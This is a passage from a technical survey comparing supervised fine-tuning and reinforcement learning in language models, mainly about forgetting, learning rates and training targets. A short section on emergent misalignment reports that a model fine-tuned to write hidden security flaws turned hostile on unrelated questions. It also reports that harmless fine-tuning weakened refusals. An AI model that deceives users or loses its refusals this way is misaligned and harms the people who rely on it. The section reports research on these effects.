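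The first term concerns meaning and the other two concern style. For a given prompt and model, SFT and RL change the first term in the same direction. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference among wordings ($\beta_a = 0$) never develops one. SFT, by contrast, has to fit the teacher's preferences among wordings.

Suppose the teacher always writes "Yes" for one meaning but alternates between "No" and "Incorrect" for the other. Training raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of its unused synonym "Correct", while "No" and "Incorrect" stay level with each other. Suppose also that the correct answer to a prompt is no, and the model favours that meaning by 0.1. If the style term for "Yes" has grown to 0.2, "Yes" scores 0.1 higher than "No" or "Incorrect", and the model answers wrongly even though every training target was correct.

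The damage reaches earlier tasks because the style weights depend on the prompts. If the new task's prompts have average $\mu$, the teacher uses wording $a$ for a fraction $\rho_a$ of the answers with its meaning, and each meaning has $M$ wordings, the first averaged step of size $\eta$ changes $\beta_a$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho_a - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

plus a component along the direction that separates yes from no. The part along $\mu$ has nothing to do with the right answer, yet it affects the score of any prompt that overlaps with $\mu$, including prompts from the old task. Liang and colleagues prove that a model which starts with perfect accuracy on the old task will then make errors on both tasks, provided that $\mu$ is not zero and the teacher's favourite wording is more dominant for one meaning than for the other. Under the same conditions RL keeps perfect accuracy.

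The theorem covers SFT only up to a certain amount of training, and the error it guarantees may be small. It also assumes that representations are fixed and that the model starts with no preference among wordings, but every pretrained language model has such preferences. Within these limits, the theorem agrees with the oracle experiment. If a teacher used all wordings equally often, it would share the starting model's lack of preference, and the average step would have no component along $\mu$.

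### Tests of the KL law

A divergence measured on the new task does not by itself guarantee anything about performance on old tasks. If we measured it on an old task's prompts, Pinsker's inequality would limit the fall in accuracy on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and also states that staying close to the old model on new prompts prevents forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old. Developers rarely have the old data, so a predictor that needs only data from the new task would be very useful.

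An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests how the law could fail. Their models learned new facts about invented places equally well whether or not the invented names resembled real ones, but forgot far more about real places when the names were similar. The researchers did not report the divergence on the new questions. If it was similar in both cases, it could not have predicted the difference in forgetting.

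Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, partly because the divergence was in the hundreds of nats or more for SFT on arithmetic puzzles and below 65 on the other tasks. Within each task, the correlation calculated from their figures for two small models is between 0.75 and 0.90. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between SFT and RL, which had low divergence and little forgetting. Among the SFT runs, a larger divergence often went with less forgetting. On general-knowledge questions, one Llama model lost 34.6 points in one run with a divergence of 39 nats and 28.9 points in another with a divergence of 48.

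Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the law on two models and two sets of documents. After training on the news passages, all four correlations between divergence and forgetting were positive, from +0.22 to +0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest at −0.55, so a larger divergence tended to go with less forgetting. But each correlation is based on only six trained models, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These results show that the law has not been reliable outside its original setting, but they don't show that it is false. For now, the divergence seems a good guide to large differences between training methods but a poor one for choosing between two SFT runs.

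### Scaling laws and pretraining data

Another way to predict forgetting uses only the size of the model and the dataset. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each on text from twelve domains, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens per domain. They measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pretraining text, at the point where the loss on new text from the target domain was lowest. In some runs they replaced a fraction $p$ of the fine-tuning data with pretraining data. With $N$ parameters and $D$ fine-tuning tokens, the results fitted

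$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each domain. The average error was about 0.5 percent of the pretraining loss. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30, so apart from the constant $E$, ten times as many parameters divide the forgetting by 5.5 and ten times as much fine-tuning data doubles it. More data causes more forgetting because the model trains for longer before it begins to overfit.

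For fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the fitted law gives these rises in the pretraining loss:

| Model | No pretraining data | 1 percent pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 |

About 0.06 of each figure is the constant $E$. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the benefit of the final, smaller steps. Mixing in 1 percent of pretraining data barely changed the loss on the target domain and sometimes lowered it. It reduced forgetting most for domains unlike the pretraining text. By the fitted law, mixing in this data divides the forgetting above $E$ by about 28 for mathematics exercises but only 2 for Wikipedia.

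*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) seems to conflict with the finding that such a small share is enough. It proves that, for a distribution with an old and a new component, if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old component, the ideal model gives that component a share $\lambda$ of its probability. With 1 percent old data, only 1 percent of the old behaviour would survive. The two results differ because the components in the proof split the same total probability. In language modelling, the context usually shows whether the text is a web page or a scientific paper, and each context has its own next-token distribution. A model flexible enough to match both would have the same ideal predictions whether old text made up 1 percent of the data or 50. The share would then affect how quickly training corrects a drift, but not the predictions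 that training converges to.

It is unclear how far these laws apply to SFT of current models. Bethune and colleagues trained small models on plain text, and their measure of forgetting, average loss on web pages, may barely change when a model loses a skill. Pretraining data also contain few examples of the instruction-following that Padmanabhan and colleagues found most fragile. Larger models do not always forget less, either. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones started from higher scores, but all of them lost substantial earlier performance in reaching high accuracy on the new task.

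### Small learning rates and low-rank updates

Much of the reported forgetting may come from large learning rates. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on classifying products in an online shop. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models usually lost much less general ability than with higher rates and did about as well on the new task. When the targets were labels without reasoning, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ preserved general ability just as well. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting severe forgetting often used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

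This is a serious objection to the language-model comparison in *RL's Razor*, where the SFT learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. Rates ten times lower might have produced SFT models with a better balance between learning the new task and keeping earlier behaviour. The objection is weaker for the robot experiment, because that sweep included 10⁻⁶.

Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgetting. If fine-tuning lowers the expected loss on the new task by $\Delta$, using updates of effective size $\lambda$, the expected loss on old text rises by at most

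$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps reduce only the second term, so the limit does not fall to zero however small they are. Both constants grow with the size of the updates on improbable tokens. This may explain why bare labels tolerated higher rates, since they contain fewer such tokens than written reasoning does.

In Padmanabhan and colleagues' results for Qwen-2.5-7B, the model lost more of its earlier abilities at the higher learning rate. They chose the lower-rate run because it learned the most among runs that lost no more than about 5 points on each of three general benchmarks. The last row uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix.

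| Training on the news passages | News questions | IFEval | MATH-Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights, rate chosen for the news task | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| All weights, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |

The second run kept about four fifths of the gain on the news questions and avoided most of the forgetting. LoRA did almost the same, so in this case restricting the update had no clear advantage over taking smaller steps. With LoRA, Qwen3-8B finished slightly above its starting values on all three general scores, but it scored 29.9 on the news questions, compared with 35.4 when all weights were trained.

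LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, which complicates these comparisons. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Lin and colleagues' LoRA models averaged 18 percent on the medical calculations, while models with all weights trained averaged 53 percent. The LoRA models learned too little to show whether LoRA protects old abilities when both methods perform equally well on the new task.

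Lower learning rates do not always reduce forgetting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass over reasoning data lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's instruction-following score from 64.2 to 54.3 percent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 40.5 percent at 10⁻⁵. The lower-rate model had also learned less, solving 29 percent of a set of competition problems, while the higher-rate model solved 44 percent. A second pass at the lower rate raised the 29 percent to 39 and left instruction-following almost unchanged. One possible reason is that a partly trained model starts to lose its old way of answering before it has learned the new one. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) found the more familiar trade-off when training a model to label parts of speech. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model avoided severe forgetting but did not learn the task.

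### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the data, without any obvious loss of ability. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave malicious or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the code alone was not the cause. Changing the model's general manner may be an easy way to make the training responses more probable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites related work as evidence that researchers still understand SFT's generalisation poorly. In its experiments, later SFT on harmless data could erase a behaviour instilled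 by earlier training, even when the model's capabilities stayed intact. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

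## Does it matter who wrote the target responses?

The NLL loss has the same formula whoever wrote the target responses, but the writer affects how far training has to move the model. Developers can collect responses from people, a stronger model, the model before fine-tuning, or the model as it trains. Responses that the model samples in its current state are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. Most experiments compare responses written by different models, but human-written responses are off-policy too.

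### When SFT takes the same step as RL

Suppose a program samples responses to a prompt from the current model, keeps the correct ones and takes one SFT step on them. Let the reward $r(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be the model's total probability of answering correctly. The kept responses follow the distribution $p(y)\,r(y)/s$, so the average direction of the step is

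$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)\,r(y)}{s}\, \nabla \log p(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p(y) = \frac{\nabla s}{s}$$

because $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$. With a 0/1 reward, $s$ is also the expected reward, so $\nabla s$ is the gradient that RL follows. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove the same equivalence for REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this type.

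For example, a model might give one correct response a probability of 0.3, another correct response 0.1 and a wrong one 0.6. Among the kept samples, the two correct responses have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The SFT step is the data distribution minus the model's, so with a step size of 1 the three logits change by +0.45, +0.15 and −0.6. RL changes them by +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24, which is the same direction at 0.4 times the length. Without the filter, the average step would be zero, so the model learns only because wrong samples are removed. The logit of the more likely correct response also rises more than the other's, so on-policy data do not by themselves preserve variety.

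With several prompts, the factor $1/s$ can change the direction too. It cancels if the program pools all the correct samples, because prompts that the model solves more often contribute more of them. It remains if every prompt has equal weight, as when developers keep one correct response for each. Compared with RL, equal weighting makes a prompt solved 1 percent of the time count 50 times as much relative to one solved half the time. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this difference.

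### What changes when the samples go stale

The equivalence holds for only one step, because after that the saved samples come from an older version of the model. Estimating RL's gradient from them would require weighting each response by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled, whereas ordinary SFT gives every response a weight of 1.

A short derivation gives the consequence. Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the samples. Since $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ for every positive $u$, the expected reward satisfies

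$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,r(y)\left(1 + \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

The right side is the SFT objective apart from terms that do not depend on the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) concludes that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, provided that $q$ covers every response the model can produce. The two sides have the same value and slope when $p = q$, meaning that the responses are freshly sampled from the current model.

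The two sides diverge as the model's distribution changes. If a correct response falls to a thousandth of its original probability, its term on the left falls by 0.999 and its term on the right by 6.9. RL barely penalizes the model for losing one correct response if another takes its place, whereas SFT keeps pulling the model back towards the exact wording of each recorded response.

When the responses come from another writer, $q$ differs from $p$ from the start. *On the Generalization of SFT* describes SFT on such data as RL that rewards only reproducing the exact response, with the reward multiplied by $1/p$. A response with a probability of one in a million therefore gets a weight of a million.

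### Three sources of responses compared

Chen, Razin and colleagues compared sources of target responses directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each of four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). Each task had between 10,000 and 13,000 training prompts.

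They trained the models in three ways:

- SFT on responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- SFT on the initial model's own responses, with five samples per prompt.
- RL with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response with others to the same prompt.

Both SFT datasets contained only correct responses, and training usually lasted two passes over the data. Forgetting was measured as the average drop in accuracy across the two other tasks, a mathematics benchmark, and two safety tests.

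SFT on the 70B model's responses raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.2 points. The table shows the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models.

| Model and new task | SFT on the 70B model's responses | SFT on the initial model's responses | RL |
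|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the initial model's responses reduced forgetting in only three of the six cases. This is surprising because, with unlimited samples, the ideal model for these data would be the initial model with its wrong answers removed. *RL's Razor* built its oracle labels that way, and training on them caused less forgetting than RL. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues had at most five correct responses per prompt and trained on each one twice, so the model could fit those particular samples instead of the distribution they came from.

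In another experiment, Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by having two Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass, again keeping only the correct ones. There was little or no forgetting by the time accuracy on the new task matched that of SFT on the 70B model's responses. SFT on responses saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself, with slightly smaller gains. Nearly on-policy data may therefore be enough to limit forgetting, which matters because sampling at every step takes a lot of compute.

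They also tested whether RL's advantage comes from GRPO's penalty for moving away from the initial model or from its comparison of responses within a group. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Training with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses within a group, also caused little forgetting on most tasks. However, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's Countdown accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so the low forgetting may be partly due to how little the model learned.

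### RL as a reverse divergence, and the two-peak simulation

RL with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the initial model. Define a target distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \lambda \ln(p^*/p_0) + \lambda \ln Z$, and substituting this into the RL objective turns it into

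$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \lambda \ln Z$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, so this kind of RL minimises the reverse KL divergence from $p^*$. Chen and colleagues normally used $\lambda = 0.05$, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. In practice, $p^*$ is then the initial model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is also the ideal result of SFT on the initial model's correct responses. The two methods have almost the same target distribution, so the difference in forgetting must come from how training approaches it.

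Chen and colleagues illustrate the two approaches with the bell curves described earlier. The full target has an old peak at −3 with 75 percent of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with 25 percent. Training with the forward divergence caused slightly less forgetting than training with the reverse when the model had one curve, but more forgetting when it had two.

In the two-curve case, the model starts with one curve near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Under the forward divergence, all the samples come from the new peak, so training on them moves probability away from the old curve. Under the reverse divergence, most samples come from the old curve, where the model already fits, and the spare curve moves towards the new peak.

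The contrast between the two divergences is fragile. The forward runs that forgot used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reverse runs used 0.01. At 0.01, the forward runs failed to reach the new peak. When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak farther from the spare curve, the reverse runs began to forget as well.

The two objectives can also differ in their targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses a similar mixture, in which the model gives the old peak a share $w$ of its probability. If the peaks do not overlap and all the data are new, the forward divergence contains the term $-\ln(1-w)$, which is lowest when $w = 0$. The reverse divergence in this analysis has a target that gives the old peak a share $a$, and contains

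$$w \ln \frac{w}{a} + (1-w) \ln \frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

which is lowest when $w = a$. The old peak survives because it is part of the target. In RL, the penalty puts the old behaviour into the target, but Chen and colleagues' models usually kept their earlier abilities without a penalty. The simulation therefore leaves part of the real result unexplained.

### How much was the learning rate?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran four of these comparisons with the data Chen and colleagues released. They first used the SFT learning rates in the released code, then rates five to ten times lower with batches of 16 or 32 responses instead of 128. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

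| Model and new task | SFT, released settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared although the targets stayed the same, so off-policy responses do not make catastrophic forgetting inevitable. Chen and colleagues had found that lower learning rates kept SFT from reaching the same accuracy on the new task. The smaller batches may explain the better result here, because a batch of 16 gives eight times as many updates per pass through the data as a batch of 128. RL still forgot less in the 1B model. Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT but not RL in this comparison, so RL may be able to do better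 than the table shows.

### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations for on-policy training instead. The student is the model given only the question, and it writes a response. The teacher is a copy of the model whose prompt also contains a demonstration. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's response.

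A demonstration in the prompt changes the model's distribution less than training on it does. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right call in 42 percent of cases without a demonstration and in all cases with one. With the demonstration, its distribution was 0.68 nats from the base model's, compared with 1.26 nats after SFT on the demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues derived SDFT from the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence worked best in practice. Training on the student's own text may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence.

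*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests freshness more directly. A model trained with SFT on the initial self-teacher's successful responses learned less about programming and forgot more than one trained with on-policy self-distillation.

The advantage of SDFT shrinks when SFT is well tuned. When Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for new-task gain and retention together, the two did about equally well on chemistry questions and tool use. SDFT was clearly better on bar exam questions. Among runs that lost no more than 3 points of earlier performance, the best gain was 18.5 points with SDFT and 7.3 with SFT. SDFT took about 1.9 times as much training computation, and it also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

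Self-distillation can also do harm. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving the teacher extra information, such as a solution to the problem, lowered the accuracy of five reasoning models on competition mathematics by up to 17 percent of its original value.

### Targets the base model finds unlikely

According to *MixSD* (2026), outside responses cause forgetting because they contain many tokens with very low probability under the base model. Its experiments taught Qwen3 models facts about an invented world. Ordinary SFT used standard answers as targets, while MixSD used new targets that the base model wrote one token at a time. Each token came from the model with the right answer in its prompt with probability $1-\lambda$, and otherwise from the model without the answer. Here $\lambda$ is a mixing rate, not the RL penalty.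 Training then used the ordinary NLL loss, with the answer removed from the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of facts learned and the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Training | 1.7B: facts | 1.7B: benchmarks | 8B: facts | 8B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 72.2 |
| SFT on standard answers | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 46.1 |
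| MixSD, $\lambda = 0$ | 96 | 8.6 | 100 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97 | 40.3 | 97 | 72.4 |
| MixSD, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 71 | 36.1 | 73 | 70.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 99 | 61.8 |

On the fact datasets, 27 to 42 percent of the tokens in standard answers had a loss above 8 nats under the base model (a probability below about 0.0003). In the new targets, with $\lambda = 0.3$, the share was 4 to 8 percent. Each such token produces almost the largest possible gradient on the logits, so replacing most of them should make training gentler. The new targets still contained most of the distinct unlikely tokens, which often carry the new information.

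The smaller model's results don't fit the simple rule that a model should learn from its own words. With $\lambda = 0$, every target token came from the model itself, yet the benchmark average was lower than after ordinary SFT. On-policy self-distillation did even worse. Tokens the model generated without the answer seem to have mattered, perhaps because training on them rehearses its old behaviour, but too many prevented the model from learning the facts.

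The type of error also changed. After ordinary SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the 1.7B model's errors on MMLU were unrelated names from the invented world, and most of the rest were short answers in the training format. Only 0.4 percent were coherent but mistaken attempts, compared with at least 71 percent after MixSD. The misplaced names are a clear case of the borrowed answers that Ren and Sutherland suspected, because the researchers counted what the model wrote.

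Rehearsal experiments isolate the writer's effect better because they can keep the prompts fixed. In rehearsal, developers mix prompts for older abilities into the new training data. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on company documents, chat answers written by Qwen3-8B preserved its conversational abilities better than answers by the larger Qwen3-32B. *InstructReplay* (2026) likewise found that, on average, a model's own answers preserved general performance better than the dataset's answers to the same prompts.

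*Cortex* (2026) reports a far larger effect for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Replacing the model's own rehearsal answers with Gemini 3 Pro's cut the success rate of factual edits from 89.5 to 21.4 percent and MMLU accuracy from 75.8 to 15.9 percent. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a format that could be scored, though it may also have lost knowledge.

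Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that rehearsal on text the model wrote itself nearly eliminated forgetting, even at high learning rates, unless pretraining had already used up most of the model's capacity. A model with so little capacity left could not absorb new information without overwriting some of the old.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

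*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reported that what models learned through RL carried over to unfamiliar versions of a task, while SFT tended to make them memorise the training data. The title became a common summary of the difference between the methods. Researchers later questioned whether such comparisons give SFT equally good data.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. RL raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem roughly matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks. Responses from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B were better SFT targets than responses from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70 percent from the RL-trained model and 30 percent from Qwen3-14B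 worked best.

However, RL had sampled eight responses to each problem, so it had used much more data. Hou and colleagues then built larger SFT datasets. With about 39,000 correct responses, as many as were sampled during RL, SFT came close to RL on the other benchmarks. When they added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, SFT matched RL, perhaps because many of these responses contained useful intermediate steps. At this size, SFT on a mixture with 90 percent of the responses from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

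These results are strong evidence against the idea that the NLL loss inevitably leads to memorisation. They are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the best datasets depended on an RL run to produce most of their responses. The benchmark average also reflects both reasoning and answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1 percent, far below what guessing would score.

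Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more responses per problem to rare solution methods. They made datasets with one, two, four or eight responses per problem and had a language model label the methods in each. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods on MMLU-Pro more often and more often successfully. A method counted as present only if it appeared at least 100 times, so the larger datasets contained more methods partly because they had more responses in total. Because total size grew with the number of responses per problem, the experiment does not show whether eight responses to one problem are better than one response to each of eight problems.

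Training on several responses per prompt does not always help. Corrêa and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on its own valid solutions to planning puzzles, keeping only the shortest solution to each puzzle. Results got worse when they kept several or broke ties at random. Extra solutions probably help when they add useful methods and hurt when they are longer, clumsier versions of a solution the model already has.

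### What a model cannot learn from its own samples

Training a model on its own correct samples can only reinforce what it already does at least occasionally. If it solves a problem one time in a thousand, five samples include a correct solution only about 0.5 percent of the time, and otherwise the filter leaves nothing to train on for that problem. The 70B model's responses weren't limited this way, and training on them raised Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval accuracy by 25.2 points, compared with 18.4 for RL.

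A model can give the right answer a probability close to zero if it has never encountered the fact. Thinking Machines therefore recommends SFT on outside text to make new tokens possible, then on-policy training to choose among them. In its experiment, SFT on 400,000 responses from another model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 percent on a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scored each token of the student's own responses, then raised this to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts.

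The limit can move as the model improves. Corrêa and colleagues repeated their cycle of sampling, filtering and SFT five times, using 1,000 puzzles of each of three types. The number of puzzles solved roughly tripled for two types and rose fivefold for the third. On the block-stacking puzzles, the initial model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth version found many of up to 35. Training on solutions to easy puzzles had enabled the model to solve some of the harder ones, and those solutions could then be used in the next round of training.

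## When does another loss do better?

A one-hot target is a poor fit when the observed token is a mistake or one of several good choices, so researchers have proposed many other losses for SFT. Xie and colleagues show that most of them amount to a different choice of target. At each position, the target is

$$Q = \gamma\, e_y + (1-\gamma)\, h$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot target for the observed token, $\gamma$ is a share between 0 and 1, and $h$ is another distribution over the vocabulary. Since the logit gradient of the cross-entropy is $p - Q$, any loss with logit gradient $g$ has the implied target $p - g$.

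Suppose the training text is "I like coffee", and both the base model and the model in training give "coffee" a probability of 0.4, "tea" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.3. Four losses then have these targets:

| Loss | Share on the observed token | Where the rest goes | Target for "coffee" | Target for "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | nowhere | 1 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, rate 0.2 | 0.8 | evenly over the vocabulary | 0.8 | almost 0 |
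| NLL plus a KL penalty of strength 0.25 | 0.8 | the base model's distribution | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| NLL weighted by the token's probability | 0.4 | the model's current distribution | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Label smoothing, which reduced overconfidence in the experiments described earlier, gives "tea" no more than any other token. A KL penalty keeps the base model's preferences among the alternatives. The penalised loss is $-\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$, where $p_0$ is the base model. The penalty equals the cross-entropy against $p_0$ minus a constant, so the observed token's share is $1/(1+\lambda)$. Averaged over the data distribution $q$, the ideal model is the mixture

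$$\frac{q + \lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, a fifth of this mixture is the base model, so "Tea" keeps a probability of about 0.06 however often training repeats the sentence. This gives training a stopping point, which NLL lacks. The ideal model also keeps a fifth of the probability that the base model gives to mistakes. The penalty requires running a second model during training or storing its predictions. It applies only to text in the SFT dataset, so it protects behaviour on other text only indirectly.

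With weighting, by contrast, the part of the target that equals the model's current distribution produces no gradient, because the model already matches it. The target also changes as the model does. If the probability of "coffee" reached 0.64, its next target would be 0.87, so repeated training on this sentence still leads to certainty. When a context has only one observed continuation, weighting changes only how fast the model becomes certain.

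### Weighting tokens by their probability

Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study weighted losses through a family with one adjustable number:

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1 - p^a}{a}$$

As $a$ approaches 0, $f_a$ becomes NLL, and at $a = 1$ it is $1 - p$. The slope of $f_a$ is $-p^{a-1}$, compared with $-1/p$ for NLL. A gradient step therefore pushes up the target's logit in proportion to $p^a(1-p)$, which is $p^a$ times the $1-p$ for NLL.

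| Probability of the target token | Push with NLL | Push with $a = 1$ | Push with $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

The push is largest at $p = a/(1+a)$, which is 0.5 for $a = 1$ and 0.91 for $a = 10$. In the earlier example of a 100-token response, the five surprising tokens account for 71 percent of the total push under NLL but 11 percent with $a = 1$.

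*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each target token's loss by the token's probability $p$. DFT treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so it produces the same updates as $a = 1$. If the weight were differentiated too, training would minimize $-p \log p$. When $p$ is below $1/e$ (about 0.37), that loss falls as $p$ falls, so training would make unlikely target tokens even less likely.

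Training with DFT on 100,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks from 15.9 to 31.6 percent, while training with NLL raised it to 18.0 percent. DFT also beat NLL on four other models, by 1.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

### Mathematics, medicine and unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues compared the losses on tasks where base models already had different levels of ability. The mean token probabilities given earlier indicate that this ability was strong in mathematics, moderate in medicine and almost absent on the character puzzles.

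For mathematics, they trained four models for one pass on 67,000 problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. They also tested a version of NLL that ignores every token with a probability below 0.2.

| Model | Base | NLL | NLL, ignoring tokens below 0.2 | $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
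| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The thresholded NLL did about as well as $1 - p$, so the advantage seems to come from giving unlikely tokens little or no weight rather than from the exact formula. In a further test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the least likely tenth of the tokens accounted for most of NLL's shortfall.

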